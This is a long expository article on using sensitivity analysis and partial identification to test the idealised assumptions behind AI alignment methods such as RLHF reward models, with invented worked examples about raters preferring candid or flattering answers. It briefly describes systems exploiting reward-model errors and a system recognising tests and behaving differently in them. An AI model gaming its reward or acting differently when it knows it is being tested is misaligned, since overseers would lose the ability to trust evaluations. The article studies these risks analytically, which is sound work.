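# Sensitivity analysis for alignment methods that rest on idealised assumptions

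## Idealised assumptions in alignment and what sensitivity analysis does about them

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend. Much of this work consists of inferring what people want from what they choose, and how a system will behave in use from how it behaved in tests. These inferences need simplifying premises, many of which developers know or suspect are false in detail. For example, people do not choose according to a formula, and test tasks differ from real ones. An idealised assumption is a premise that a method needs but that is false in detail.

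A method can still be useful when its assumptions are not exactly true. An engineer who treats a steel beam as perfectly rigid gets a usable answer for most beams. Sensitivity analysis, as statisticians, epidemiologists and econometricians use the term, studies how wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion fails.

### How preference learning works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the predominant alignment method for large language models, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026). Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it further on a small set of good example answers. The resulting model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Raters compare answers rather than score them because people can rarely put a meaningful number on a paragraph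 but can usually say which of two is better. Some developers use a language model as an automated judge instead of a human rater.

The choices then have to become scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that the odds of preferring one answer to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

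Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap in scores from raters' choices. If 70 of 100 raters prefer a candid answer about somebody's business plan to a flattering one, the odds are 70 to 30. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.85, so the candid answer scores 0.85 points higher. Only the gap has any meaning, because adding five points to every score doesn't change the predicted choices.

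The formula also implies preferences that nobody has measured. If the candid answer leads the flattering one by 0.85, and the flattering one leads an evasive one by 0.85, then the candid answer must lead the evasive one by 1.69 and win about 84 per cent of the time, whatever raters would choose if shown that pair. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that real preferences can even be circular, which no set of scores can reproduce.

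Developers need to score answers that raters have not compared, so they train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. For each comparison, the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if the score is one point lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average penalty.

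In the last stage, developers train the starting model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They subtract a penalty that grows as the system's output probabilities move away from their starting values. Without it, Rawat explains, the system exploits inaccuracies in the reward model and earns high scores with degenerate answers. In the ideal result, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(score ÷ weight), where the weight sets the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the candid and the flattering answer from the earlier example. With a weight of 0.25, the trained system gives the candid answer 97 per cent of the time. With a weight of 0.1, it gives the flattering one about once in 4,800 tries. Although raters were split 70–30, the system gives the majority's choice almost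 every time, and it would do the same if the majority had preferred flattery.

Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model's own probabilities to fit the comparisons, but it relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula.

### Inferring wants from behaviour, and arguing for safety

Preference learning uses comparisons that people make on request, while inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from their ordinary behaviour, given a model of how wants produce actions. Suppose a commuter takes a 25-minute road along the river on four mornings out of five and a 20-minute road through town on the fifth. If commuters choose by the logistic formula, odds of four to one mean that the river road's reward is 1.39 points higher, and the natural reading is that the commuter values the view more than the five minutes saved. But if the commuter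 wrongly believes that the town road is full of roadworks, the same choices are no evidence about the view. The inference depends on an assumption about what the commuter knows, which a record of routes cannot test. Rawat notes the general result that many different rewards can account for the same behaviour.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a hospital that wants an AI system to draft discharge letters might claim that the letters will not lead to serious medication errors, and support the claim with 2,000 test letters that contained none. This argument rests on the idealised assumption that the system behaves on the wards as it did in the test. A reviewer who finds that the test letters all came from routine admissions has found a defeater, which is a specific doubt that would break a step of the argument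 if it proved true.

### Error that more data does not remove

All three cases contain two kinds of error, and the usual statistics measure only one. Leamer's *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983) treats the uncertainty of an estimate as the sum of two parts. Sampling uncertainty comes from having seen only some of the cases, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Misspecification uncertainty comes from a mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the data, and it stays the same however large the sample gets. In Leamer's example, a room full of volunteers measure the width of a coin with rulers and arrive at 1.325 millimetres, with a standard error of 0.013. Three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error but hardly improve the measurement, because by then the rulers limit its accuracy, and it would make more sense to buy a micrometer.

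A biased survey is a numerical example of the same thing. Suppose a company wants to know what share of its users would rather have an assistant that corrects them than one that agrees with them. That share is the target quantity, the number the claim is about, and in this example it is exactly 50 per cent. The company emails a questionnaire, and 8 per cent of the users who prefer correction reply, compared with 6 per cent of the rest. The expected share of replies in favour of correction is therefore 8 in 14, or about 57 per cent.

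With 100 replies, the usual 95 per cent margin is about ten points either way. The company would typically report a range of 47 to 67 per cent, which contains the true figure. With 100,000 replies, the margin falls to 0.3 points and the reported range is 56.8 to 57.4 per cent, with the true figure far outside it. A thousand times as much data reduces the typical error, counting bias and chance together, only from 8.7 points to 7.1. A properly random sample of 49 users would have been as accurate as the 100,000 replies.

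Real surveys have gone wrong on this scale. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccination. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by about 4 points. Bradley and colleagues express the error as the product of three factors: the correlation between responding and having the trait being measured, the square root of the ratio of people missed to people reached, and the spread of the trait in the population. With some 255 million adults and 250,000 responses, the second factor is about 32, so when the population is split nearly evenly, a correlation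 of only 0.01 produces an error of 16 points. They calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey estimated vaccine uptake no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the study, argues that no single number sums up a survey's fitness for every use, and that for deciding where to send resources, the same survey was as useful as thousands of randomly sampled responses a week. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. The survey's ranking of the states by uptake barely agreed with the official one in March 2021 (a rank correlation of 0.31) but agreed fairly well by May (0.78).

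Preference data behave in the same way. Rawat simulated a worker who cares about both wages and working conditions, and had several methods learn the worker's tastes from comparisons between pairs of careers. A method with the right formula reached 99.9 per cent of the best attainable outcome after 25 comparisons. A method that treated working conditions as the same in every job levelled off at 91 per cent, even with 5,000 comparisons. A neural network with no such restriction reached 99.9 per cent on those 5,000 comparisons, so the shortfall came from the false assumption rather than a lack of information in the data.

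Sometimes the data lack the information needed to estimate the right quantity. Frauen and colleagues describe a project in which an automated judge favours long answers and there are no unbiased human labels to compare it with. Collecting more judged examples then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and using a better model doesn't correct the error.

Econometricians treat this second situation as a question of identification, meaning whether unlimited data and the assumptions would together determine the target quantity. Kline and Tamer (2022) stress in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification* that this question is separate from sample size. When the data and assumptions narrow the target quantity to a range rather than a single value, the quantity is partially identified, and the values in that range form the identified set. Identification error is the part of the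 error that would remain with unlimited data. A standard error does not measure it, and Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) observe in *Challenges in Statistics* that the figures researchers routinely report need not reveal how far a result depends on its assumptions.

### Three questions about a doubtful assumption

The company with the 57 per cent result knows that 7 per cent of the users it wrote to have replied, but it does not know the reply rate for each group. It would like to announce that most of its users want to be corrected, but to do so it would have to assume that both groups were equally likely to reply.

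A sensitivity analysis can drop the assumption and report the range of answers that remains. Of everyone the company wrote to, 4 per cent replied in favour of correction and 3 per cent against. The 93 per cent who did not reply could all be on one side or all on the other, so the true share in favour lies between 4 and 97 per cent, a range so wide that it is nearly useless. Assuming only that neither group was more than twice as likely to reply as the other narrows the range to between 40 and 73 per cent. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of reporting guidelines, gives a medical example. Researchers comparing two generations of contraceptive pill lacked data for 26 per cent of the patients who had died and only 3 per cent of those who had lived. They estimated how many of the missing women had taken a pill, then reran the analysis twice,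 once as if all of those pill users had taken the older kind and once as if all had taken the newer.

*How large a violation would overturn the result?* Answering this requires a sensitivity parameter, a number that measures how badly the assumption fails. The natural choice here is the ratio between the two reply rates, where 1 means that the assumption holds. The smallest violation that would overturn the conclusion is called the tipping point. Here the majority disappears at a ratio of 4 to 3, so users who like correction need only be a third more likely to reply. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) describes this procedure as a reversal of ordinary practice, because the analyst fixes the conclusion and looks for the weakest assumptions that still support it.

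Masten and Poirier's example concerns young men in northern Uganda, some of whom a rebel group had abducted and forced to fight. If abduction was as good as random among men of similar age and household size, then avoiding abduction raised wages on average. But the conclusion that avoiding it did not lower average wages is guaranteed only if each man's chance of abduction, given what he could have earned, is within about 4 percentage points of the chance for men of his age and household size. They judged the result fragile.

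*How fast does the result move under small violations?* Near a ratio of 1, each extra 1 per cent in the relative reply rate lowers the company's estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point. Such slopes take little computation, even for complicated models. In *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments*, Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2014) proposed that economists publish them alongside their estimates, so that readers who doubt an assumption can work out the approximate bias. But a slope is accurate only close to the starting point. At the full 4-to-3 ratio, it predicts a drop of 8.2 points, while the true drop is 7.1.

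The range and the tipping point carry much the same information, because the tipping point is the violation at which the widening range first reaches a value that contradicts the claim. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) accordingly presents worst-case bounds first and builds its sensitivity analysis out of them. We cannot tell from the company's 57 per cent whether a reply-rate ratio of 4 to 3 is likely. Leamer said that the data contain no information about the size of the bias and that the analyst has to judge it on other grounds.

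### Where the methods came from, and a namesake

The first well-known use of sensitivity analysis came out of the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that a hidden confounder, an unmeasured factor affecting both the supposed cause and the outcome, might explain why smokers got lung cancer so much more often. For example, a gene might both incline people to smoke and make them prone to the disease. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009) that such a factor would have to be about nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which most experts found incredible. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) describes their argument as turning the mere possibility of confounding into a question of how strong the confounding must be. In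 the early 1980s Leamer complained that economists fitted perhaps thousands of models and published the one they liked, and he urged them to report the full range of estimates from a class of models. Michael McAleer, Adrian Pagan and Paul Volker objected in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* that choosing the class was as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was meant to cure. The same objection applies to any range whose limits an analyst picks by hand. From 1989–90 the econometrician Charles Manski took a more radical approach, asking what the data could establish with almost no assumptions and then adding assumptions back one at a time.

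Researchers have adopted sensitivity analysis more slowly than this history might suggest. Cinelli and colleagues find that empirical researchers still seldom use it, despite wide agreement that they should. Frauen and colleagues list sensitivity analysis and partial identification for preference data among the opportunities for future research.

Engineers also use the term "sensitivity analysis" for ranking a model's inputs by how much they affect its output. A hydrologist might raise the rainfall in a flood simulation by a tenth, then do the same with the soil's absorption, and note which change moves the predicted water level more. This ranking assumes that the simulation's equations are right, whereas the methods described here allow for the possibility that the equations themselves, or the assumptions about how the data reached the analyst, are wrong. An analyst can combine the two approaches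 by making the doubtful assumption an input to the simulation and varying it. For instance, the input could set how far simulated raters depart from the Bradley-Terry formula.

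## Writing down the claim and the assumptions it rests on

An auditor needs a conclusion specific enough to be proved wrong before asking how wrong an assumption can be. "Our raters prefer candour" could mean that most raters would pick a candid answer over a flattering one, that candid answers get higher scores on average, or that a candid system would beat a flattering one on most prompts. One of these claims can be true while another is false, so the auditor needs to define the target quantity before choosing a method for estimating it.

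### How drug trials separate the question from the analysis

Drug regulators have a written procedure for stating a claim and the assumptions it rests on. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, set it out in the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually known as E9(R1). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the same text as guidance for industry in *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021).

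Suppose some patients in a trial of a new painkiller also take another medicine. The company running the trial might want to know how patients fare on the new drug whatever else they take, or how they would have fared if no other medicine had been available. Measurements made after a patient takes the other medicine help answer the first question directly, but not the second. ICH accepts that either question may be the right one, and asks the company to choose before it designs the trial.

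The remaining steps follow a fixed order. The company describes the target quantity, which ICH calls the estimand, by specifying the treatments, the population, the outcome measured on each patient, the handling of events such as stopping the drug, and the summary number that compares the groups. It then picks a main method of analysis and states the key assumptions behind it. Finally, it plans sensitivity analyses that relax those assumptions while keeping the same target quantity, preferably one assumption at a time, because otherwise nobody can tell which one changed the result. ICH warns against letting the available data or a favourite method determine the target. Regulators may not accept a combination of target and method if the company cannot properly investigate how departures from its assumptions affect the result.

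A sensitivity analysis must estimate the same quantity as the main analysis. *Choosing sensitivity analyses for randomised trials* (Morris, Kahan and White, 2014) gives the example of a trial that invited some of 67,800 men to a scan for swollen arteries. A fifth of the invited men did not accept. The main analysis estimated the effect of being invited, and another estimated the effect of the scan on men who would have followed the protocol in either group. The two estimates can differ without casting doubt on either. Similarly, if 60 per cent of all raters prefer candour but only 45 per cent of teenage raters do, the second figure is not evidence against the first.

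Morris and colleagues also require that a sensitivity analysis be able to reach a different conclusion from the main analysis, and that there be real uncertainty about which of the two to believe. The first requirement rules out some checks that look reassuring. For example, a developer who trains a reward model and then repeats the training with direct preference optimisation has not tested the Bradley-Terry model, because both methods assume it.

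Not everyone uses the term so strictly. *A tutorial on sensitivity analyses in clinical trials* counts subgroup analyses and changes to the definition of the outcome as sensitivity analyses. After more than five years of using the guideline, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) were still asking ICH, in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials Topics requiring clarification*, to explain what it means by a "supplementary" analysis. ICH uses that name for analyses that help to interpret a trial without testing the assumptions of the main method.

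### When the method chooses the target

Developers of AI systems often choose a method before they state its target. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that fitting a Bradley-Terry model behaves like the Borda rule, a voting system that ranks each option by its total wins over all the others. Developers who fit this model are therefore also choosing a target, and the resulting ranking can contradict the majority's preference.

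For example, suppose 60 of 100 raters rank a candid answer first, a flattering one second and an evasive one last. The other 40 rank the flattering answer first, the evasive one second and the candid one last. If every rater judges every pair, the candid answer beats each rival by 60 to 40, but the flattering answer wins more comparisons in total, 140 to 120, because everybody prefers it to the evasive one. The fitted Bradley-Terry model therefore scores the flattering answer 0.3 points above the candid one. It predicts that 58 per cent of raters would choose the flattering answer over the candid one, when 60 per cent would choose the candid one.

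Another possible target is the win rate, meaning how often raters would prefer one system's response to another's. According to *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), the win rate does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. The data need only determine how often raters prefer one response to another, for the kinds of response the two systems produce. A developer also has to decide whose preferences count. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regard this as the central statistical challenge when raters differ. The target could be the preferences of the average rater, a subgroup, each individual or some compromise between them. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) draws a similar distinction for usage records, between how well a model would do on average across all users and how well it would do in a given context.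 The average is suited to comparing models, but recommending a model to a particular user requires knowing how well it would do in that user's context.

### Preference data as an experiment

The next step is to identify what connects the target to the data. Frauen and colleagues describe preference learning in terms of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would happen under a different choice. The prompt is the context, the pair of responses is the treatment, and the rater's preference is the outcome. We don't observe what a rater would have chosen from a different pair, just as we don't observe how a patient who received a drug would have done without it.

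*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) made a similar translation a year earlier, counting the prompt as part of the treatment. It states three conditions that together let a developer infer from recorded choices how raters would choose if shown any pair. The label must be the choice the rater would make on the pair shown, nothing unrecorded may affect both what raters see and what they prefer, and every combination of prompt and responses must have some chance of appearing.

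Frauen and colleagues leave sensitivity analysis and partial identification for preference data to future research. They also describe adapting sensitivity analysis to the evaluation of language models as "largely open". Most of the preference-learning papers they cite try to correct a bias under some new assumption, without working out how large the bias would have to be to change a conclusion. They presented this agenda in August 2026, which suggests that little had been done by then. One related study they cite works out which reward functions are compatible with a trained model's behaviour, but it concerns the model's objective rather than the raters' preferences.

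### The candour example

This invented example is used throughout. A company draws 1,000 raters at random from the population it wants to learn about. Each rater sees one request for feedback and two answers, one candid and one flattering. 200 raters skip the comparison. Among the other 800 raters, 480 prefer the candid answer and 320 prefer the flattering one. The company claims that most raters in the population prefer candour.

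ICH's headings, although written for medicines, help make the claim precise. The treatment is the pair of answers, the outcome is the answer a rater prefers, and the summary is a percentage. The target quantity is the share of raters in the population who would prefer the candid answer, and the claim is that this share exceeds 50 per cent. The claim covers only raters, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as an open question whether preferences collected in a professional setting carry over to the people who later use the system.

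The company must also decide what a skip means. ICH distinguishes data that are missing from data that do not exist. A rater who had a preference but ran out of time leaves a missing value. A rater who found the two answers equally good has no preference to record, and the target has to include a rule for such cases. If the target were the share of all raters who actively choose candour, the result would be 480 in 1,000, or 48 per cent, which is not a majority. If each skip counted as half a vote for each side, it would be 58 per cent. These figures measure different quantities, so the gap between them does not measure uncertainty about any one of them. In this example, every rater who skipped had a preference, so all 200 values are missing.

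The company's main estimate is 60 per cent (480 of 800), with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3.4 points. It assumes that the raters who skipped are like the ones who answered.

### What a typical reward model assumes

If the company then trains a reward model, and after that a system, on these comparisons, it relies on more assumptions. The table lists six, with a sensitivity parameter for each. The parameters for confounding, skips and the choice formula are adapted from published ones, and the other three are simple ones chosen for illustration.

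| Assumption | What data can do | Sensitivity parameter |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounder | Existing records cannot test it; assigning prompts at random removes the problem | Largest factor by which a hidden trait changes the odds of seeing one kind of pair (1 = no violation) |
| Skipped comparisons are like answered ones | Existing records cannot test it; following up skipped comparisons can bound the error | Difference in support for candour, in percentage points (0 = no violation) |
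| Labels record real preferences | Labels alone cannot test it; careful repeat judgements can bound the error | Share of labels that contradict the rater's real preference (0 = no violation) |
| One choice formula fits everyone | Testable if each rater makes many comparisons | Ratio between the most and least consistent raters' multipliers (1 = no violation) |
| Comparisons cover the responses later produced | Partly testable once the system exists | Share of responses unlike any in the comparisons (0 = no violation) |
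| Deployment is like testing | Nothing can test it fully before release | Largest factor by which a kind of request is more common in use than in tests (1 = no violation) |

Hidden confounding can arise when raters write their own prompts. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them, so jargon looks more popular than it would be with other people. If the developer recorded who was an expert, it could compare experts with experts. Rawat describes the usual sensitivity parameter, which limits how much an unrecorded trait can change the odds of treatment. A value of 2 means that the trait could raise the chance of seeing a jargon-filled pair from one in two to two in three. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that detailed logs of how developers assigned tasks to raters are often missing,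 so the records needed for even a partial check may not exist.

For skipped comparisons, Morris and colleagues suggest a method from clinical trials. The analyst fills in the missing outcomes as if the absent patients resembled the others, shifts every filled-in value by a fixed amount, and repeats the analysis. In the candour example, a shift of minus 10 points means assuming 50 per cent of the raters who skipped prefer candour, and the estimate falls from 60 to 58 per cent. To learn how the raters who skipped really differ from the others, the company could persuade a random sample of them to choose.

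The labels are harder to check. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should ask whether the responses are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the labels alone cannot settle the matter. In its model, three things determine a choice:

log-odds of choosing A = attention × (score of A − score of B) + default

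The default is a pull towards one answer that does not depend on the scores. The 60–40 split in the candour example has log-odds of 0.41. Raters could produce it with full attention, a score gap of 0.41 and no default. They could also produce it with no attention and a default of 0.41 towards the candid answer, perhaps because it is longer. Raters who would score flattery half a point higher if they thought about it could produce the same split with a default of 0.91 towards the candid answer. More labels of the same kind would not distinguish between these three explanations. Showing raters the same pair twice catches some carelessness, but it misses a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that rater's choices are consistent.

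The Bradley-Terry model also treats disagreement as noise around one shared set of scores. Liu and colleagues describe a common relaxation that multiplies the score gap by a number specific to each rater. When the gap is one point, a multiplier of 0.25 lowers the chance of picking the better-scored answer from 73 per cent to 56 per cent. Developers can estimate these multipliers when they have many comparisons from each rater, but the candour example has only one per rater. A positive multiplier also cannot reverse a rater's ranking, so if 320 raters really prefer flattery, the relaxed model still treats their choices as mistakes.

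Coverage matters because training changes what the system writes. Liu and colleagues point out that the trained system may favour responses that were rare or absent in the comparisons. Exact wording almost never repeats, so a coverage check has to compare features of the text, such as tone or accuracy, which somebody has to choose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied what happens when two features usually occur together. They generated preferences from a known formula based on how truthful a response was and how well it followed instructions, then tested reward models on responses where the two qualities tended to conflict. Accuracy was 64.5 per cent when the qualities were uncorrelated in the training data and 57.8 per cent when their correlation was 0.9. On new responses that resembled the training data, the same increase in correlation lowered accuracy only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent,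 so an ordinary test would have revealed little of the problem. The correlation in the full data set they used was 0.63.

Suppose a system fails on 1 per cent of test requests, and no kind of request is more than three times as common in deployment as in the tests. Its failure rate in deployment is then at most 3 per cent, assuming it handles each kind of request as it did in the tests. That assumption fails if the system can recognise a test and behaves differently in one, and limiting how much the mix of requests changes then no longer bounds the failure rate.

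The candour claim needs only two of the six assumptions: that raters who skipped are like those who answered, and that the labels record real preferences. It does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model or on what a future system will write. If the company also claims that raters chose the candid answers for their candour, it needs to rule out hidden confounders too, since whatever made those answers candid may also have made them longer or more detailed.

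### Fixing the ranges before seeing the results

A sensitivity parameter is only useful with some idea of which values are plausible, and an analyst who already knows the tipping point can choose a range that gives the result they want. In the survey described earlier, the majority disappeared once users who liked correction were a third more likely to reply than the rest. An analyst who wants to keep the result can call any ratio above 1.3 implausible, while a critic can insist that 1.5 is plausible. Both numbers look reasonable, and readers cannot tell whether the analyst chose the limit before or after finding the tipping point.

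Morris and colleagues recommend choosing sensitivity analyses in advance as far as possible, which stops researchers from picking a favourite after seeing the data. ICH asks companies to report whether they planned each analysis beforehand, added it before they knew which patients had received which treatment, or ran it after the fact. Later analyses are still legitimate, but readers can give them less weight. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) similarly proposes that researchers evaluating language models fix the target, the design and the tolerances first and, if no candidate passes, report that instead of adjusting the settings until one does.

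In the candour example, before opening the data, the company might write down that support for candour could be up to 30 points higher or lower among raters who skipped than among those who answered, and that up to 10 per cent of labels could be wrong. It should also record its reasons, because a range fixed in advance can still be too narrow. Even in drug trials, advance agreement doesn't always hold. Fletcher and colleagues report that some regulators reviewing a finished trial have asked for new target quantities, then given them more weight than the ones agreed at the start.

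## Bounding the answer without the doubtful assumption

Before opening its data, the company in the candour example wrote down that support for candour among the raters who skipped could be at most 30 points higher or lower than among those who answered. Before applying this limit, the company can work out what it can conclude from the data without any limit. Charles Manski's method for missing data does this, and in simple cases it needs only arithmetic.

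### The lowest and highest possible answers

The share of all raters who prefer the candid answer is an average over two groups:

overall share = (share among those who answered × fraction who answered) + (share among those who skipped × fraction who skipped)

The data give every number on the right except the share of those who skipped who prefer candour, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The worst-case bounds on the overall share are therefore 48 per cent (60 per cent of 80 per cent), if none of them prefer candour, and 68 per cent (48 plus 20), if all of them do.

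The width of the range is the fraction of answers that are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) shows that this holds for any yes-or-no outcome, whatever the sample size. If a fifth of 100,000 raters skipped, the range would still be 20 points wide. The range is also as narrow as the data allow, because every share between 48 and 68 per cent is compatible with what the company observed. Kline and Tamer call an identified set with this property "sharp". A set that isn't sharp can still be correct, but it includes values that a more thorough analysis would rule out.

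Since 48 per cent is not a majority, the company's claim does not follow from the data alone. But the claim fails only if at most 20 of the 200 raters who skipped prefer candour. That is 10 per cent of them, compared with 60 per cent of the raters who answered, so the tipping point is a difference of 50 points. Milder assumptions than "the two groups are alike" can therefore rescue the claim:

| Assumption about support for candour among raters who skipped | Overall share preferring candour |
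|---|---|
| None | 48 to 68% |
| Within 30 points of the raters who answered | 54 to 66% |
| Within 20 points of the raters who answered | 56 to 64% |
| No higher than among the raters who answered | 48 to 60% |
| The same as among the raters who answered | 60% |

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, call a limit on the difference between the two groups a bounded-variation assumption. Knowing only the direction of the difference can be less useful than knowing such a limit. If raters who like flattery skip because they are embarrassed to admit it, support for candour is lower among those who skipped, but the lower end of the range is still 48 per cent. All these figures assume that the recorded choices are accurate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives similar bounds for labels that are wrong rather than missing.

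Election polls have far more missing data. In the summer of 2024, *The New York Times* and Siena College interviewed 1,532 registered American voters after trying to reach more than 113,000, a response rate of about 1.4 per cent. Among those who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4 per cent preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) assumed nothing about nonrespondents and estimated Trump's support at 50.1 per cent, plus or minus 49.3. When they assumed that his support was up to 10 points lower among nonrespondents, the estimate was 49.5 per cent, plus or minus 5.1.

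Their estimates are the midpoints of the ranges, because the midpoint minimises the largest possible bias. In the candour example, the midpoint is 58 per cent, and missing answers could make it wrong by at most 10 points. The company's figure of 60 per cent could be wrong by up to 12 points.

Pollsters usually try to correct for low response by weighting, so that, for example, young people count for as much in the poll as they do in the electorate. This corrects for differences between age groups but assumes that, within each group, the people who respond are like those who don't. The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that such an assumption becomes more believable as researchers record more background variables. Dominitz and Manski disagree, because data that are missing at random given a short list of characteristics may not be missing at random given a longer one. Without some knowledge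 of the people who did not respond, weighting does not narrow the range of possible answers at all.

### Bounds on cause and effect

The same arithmetic applies to causal questions, where the missing data are outcomes that never happened. Suppose a company lets its users choose between a candid and a flattering assistant, and wants to know whether candour makes them more likely to return the following week. The target quantity is the return rate if everyone had the candid assistant minus the return rate if everyone had the flattering one. Each user has only one assistant, so the company can't observe what they would have done with the other.

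Suppose 60 per cent of users choose the candid assistant and 70 per cent of them return, while the rest choose the flattering assistant and half of them return. If everyone had the candid assistant, at least 42 per cent would return (70 per cent of 60 per cent) and at most 82 per cent, depending on what the people who chose flattery would have done. If everyone had the flattering assistant, between 20 and 80 per cent would return. The effect of candour therefore lies between −38 points (42 minus 80) and +62 points (82 minus 20).

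This range is 100 points wide whatever the data. The uncertainty about each assistant equals the fraction of users who did not choose it, and since every user chose exactly one, the two fractions add up to one, or 100 points. The online tutorial *Partial Identification* shows that the width stays at one as the sample grows from 100 to 5,000. Without any data, the effect could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, so the data halve the range. But the range always includes zero, so the data alone can never show that the treatment has an effect.

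Monotonicity assumptions, which fix the direction of a relationship but not its size, can narrow the range. One such assumption is that candour never puts anybody off returning, which cuts the range to between 0 and 62 points. This assumption can't be used to support a claim that candour doesn't put people off. Another is that people who choose the candid assistant are keener users, who would be at least as likely to return as the others if both groups had the same assistant, whichever it was. In that case part of the observed 20-point gap may be due to keenness, so candour could contribute at most 20 points, and the range is −38 to 20. With both assumptions, the range is 0 to 20.

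An instrument is a recorded characteristic that divides people into groups that are assumed to respond to the treatment in the same way. Each group has its own worst-case range, and the true value must lie in all of them. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records put the survival rate under some treatment at 40 to 70 per cent, 20 to 60 per cent and 50 to 100 per cent. If their patients are alike, the rate must be between 50 and 60 per cent. The first clinician's range does not affect this result, even though it is the narrowest. If no rate fell within all three ranges, the assumption that the patients are alike would be false.

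A company can create an instrument on purpose. Suppose that, in the candour example, a random half of the raters had used a tool in which skipping took an extra click:

| | Raters | Skipped | Chose candid answer | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool | 500 | 125 | 225 | 45 to 70% |
| Extra click to skip | 500 | 75 | 255 | 51 to 66% |

The totals are the same as before, but the overall share must now lie between 51 and 66 per cent, which is above one half. This assumes that the extra click does not change what people choose, which would be false if some raters picked an answer at random to avoid the click. A lead of one point among 500 raters could also be due to chance.

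### Are the bounds too wide to use?

In these examples, the more the company assumes, the narrower and less credible its range becomes. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Researchers have long complained that the most credible ranges are useless. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested calculating the largest error that missing answers could cause in a survey, but by 1977 Cochran had decided that the resulting figures were too large to be useful.

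Manski and others who work on partial identification reply that a wide range is a finding. The company's estimate of 60 per cent and the range of 48 to 68 per cent come from the same 1,000 raters, but only the estimate assumes that those who skipped are like those who answered. The width of the range measures how much the estimate depends on that assumption, and in the election poll the estimate depended on it almost entirely.

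The complaint is partly right, because a worst case can be absurd. Hardly anyone would believe that all 200 raters who skipped prefer flattery. Dominitz and Manski accept that ignoring credible information is a mistake too, and they defend assuming nothing only where researchers have little understanding of why the data are missing. They recommend reporting how the range changes as the assumptions get stronger, so that readers can use the range based on the strongest assumptions they believe.

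A wide range can also be enough to make a decision. Suppose the company must choose one style for everyone and wants to please as many people as possible. If it chooses candour and only 48 per cent prefer it, flattery would have pleased 52 per cent, so the shortfall is 4 points. If it chooses flattery and 68 per cent prefer candour, the shortfall is 36 points. Manski favours the minimax-regret criterion, which selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall. On that criterion the company should choose candour, even though it has not shown that most raters prefer it.

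### Sampling error around a range

The ends of the range are also estimates. The lower end, 48 per cent, is the fraction of one sample who chose the candid answer, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. A confidence interval for the identified set therefore extends below the lower end and above the upper end. As the sample grows, it shrinks towards the set rather than towards a point, as an ordinary confidence interval would.

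Kline and Tamer distinguish an interval meant to contain the whole identified set from one meant to contain only the true value. In the candour example, going 1.96 standard errors beyond each end gives 44.9 to 70.9 per cent, and intervals built this way contain the whole set in at least 95 per cent of samples. To contain only the true share, 1.645 standard errors are enough, which gives 45.4 to 70.4 per cent. The true share cannot be close to both ends of a range this wide, so only one end is at risk of missing it. If few raters had skipped, the ends would be close together and 1.645 standard errors might not be enough.

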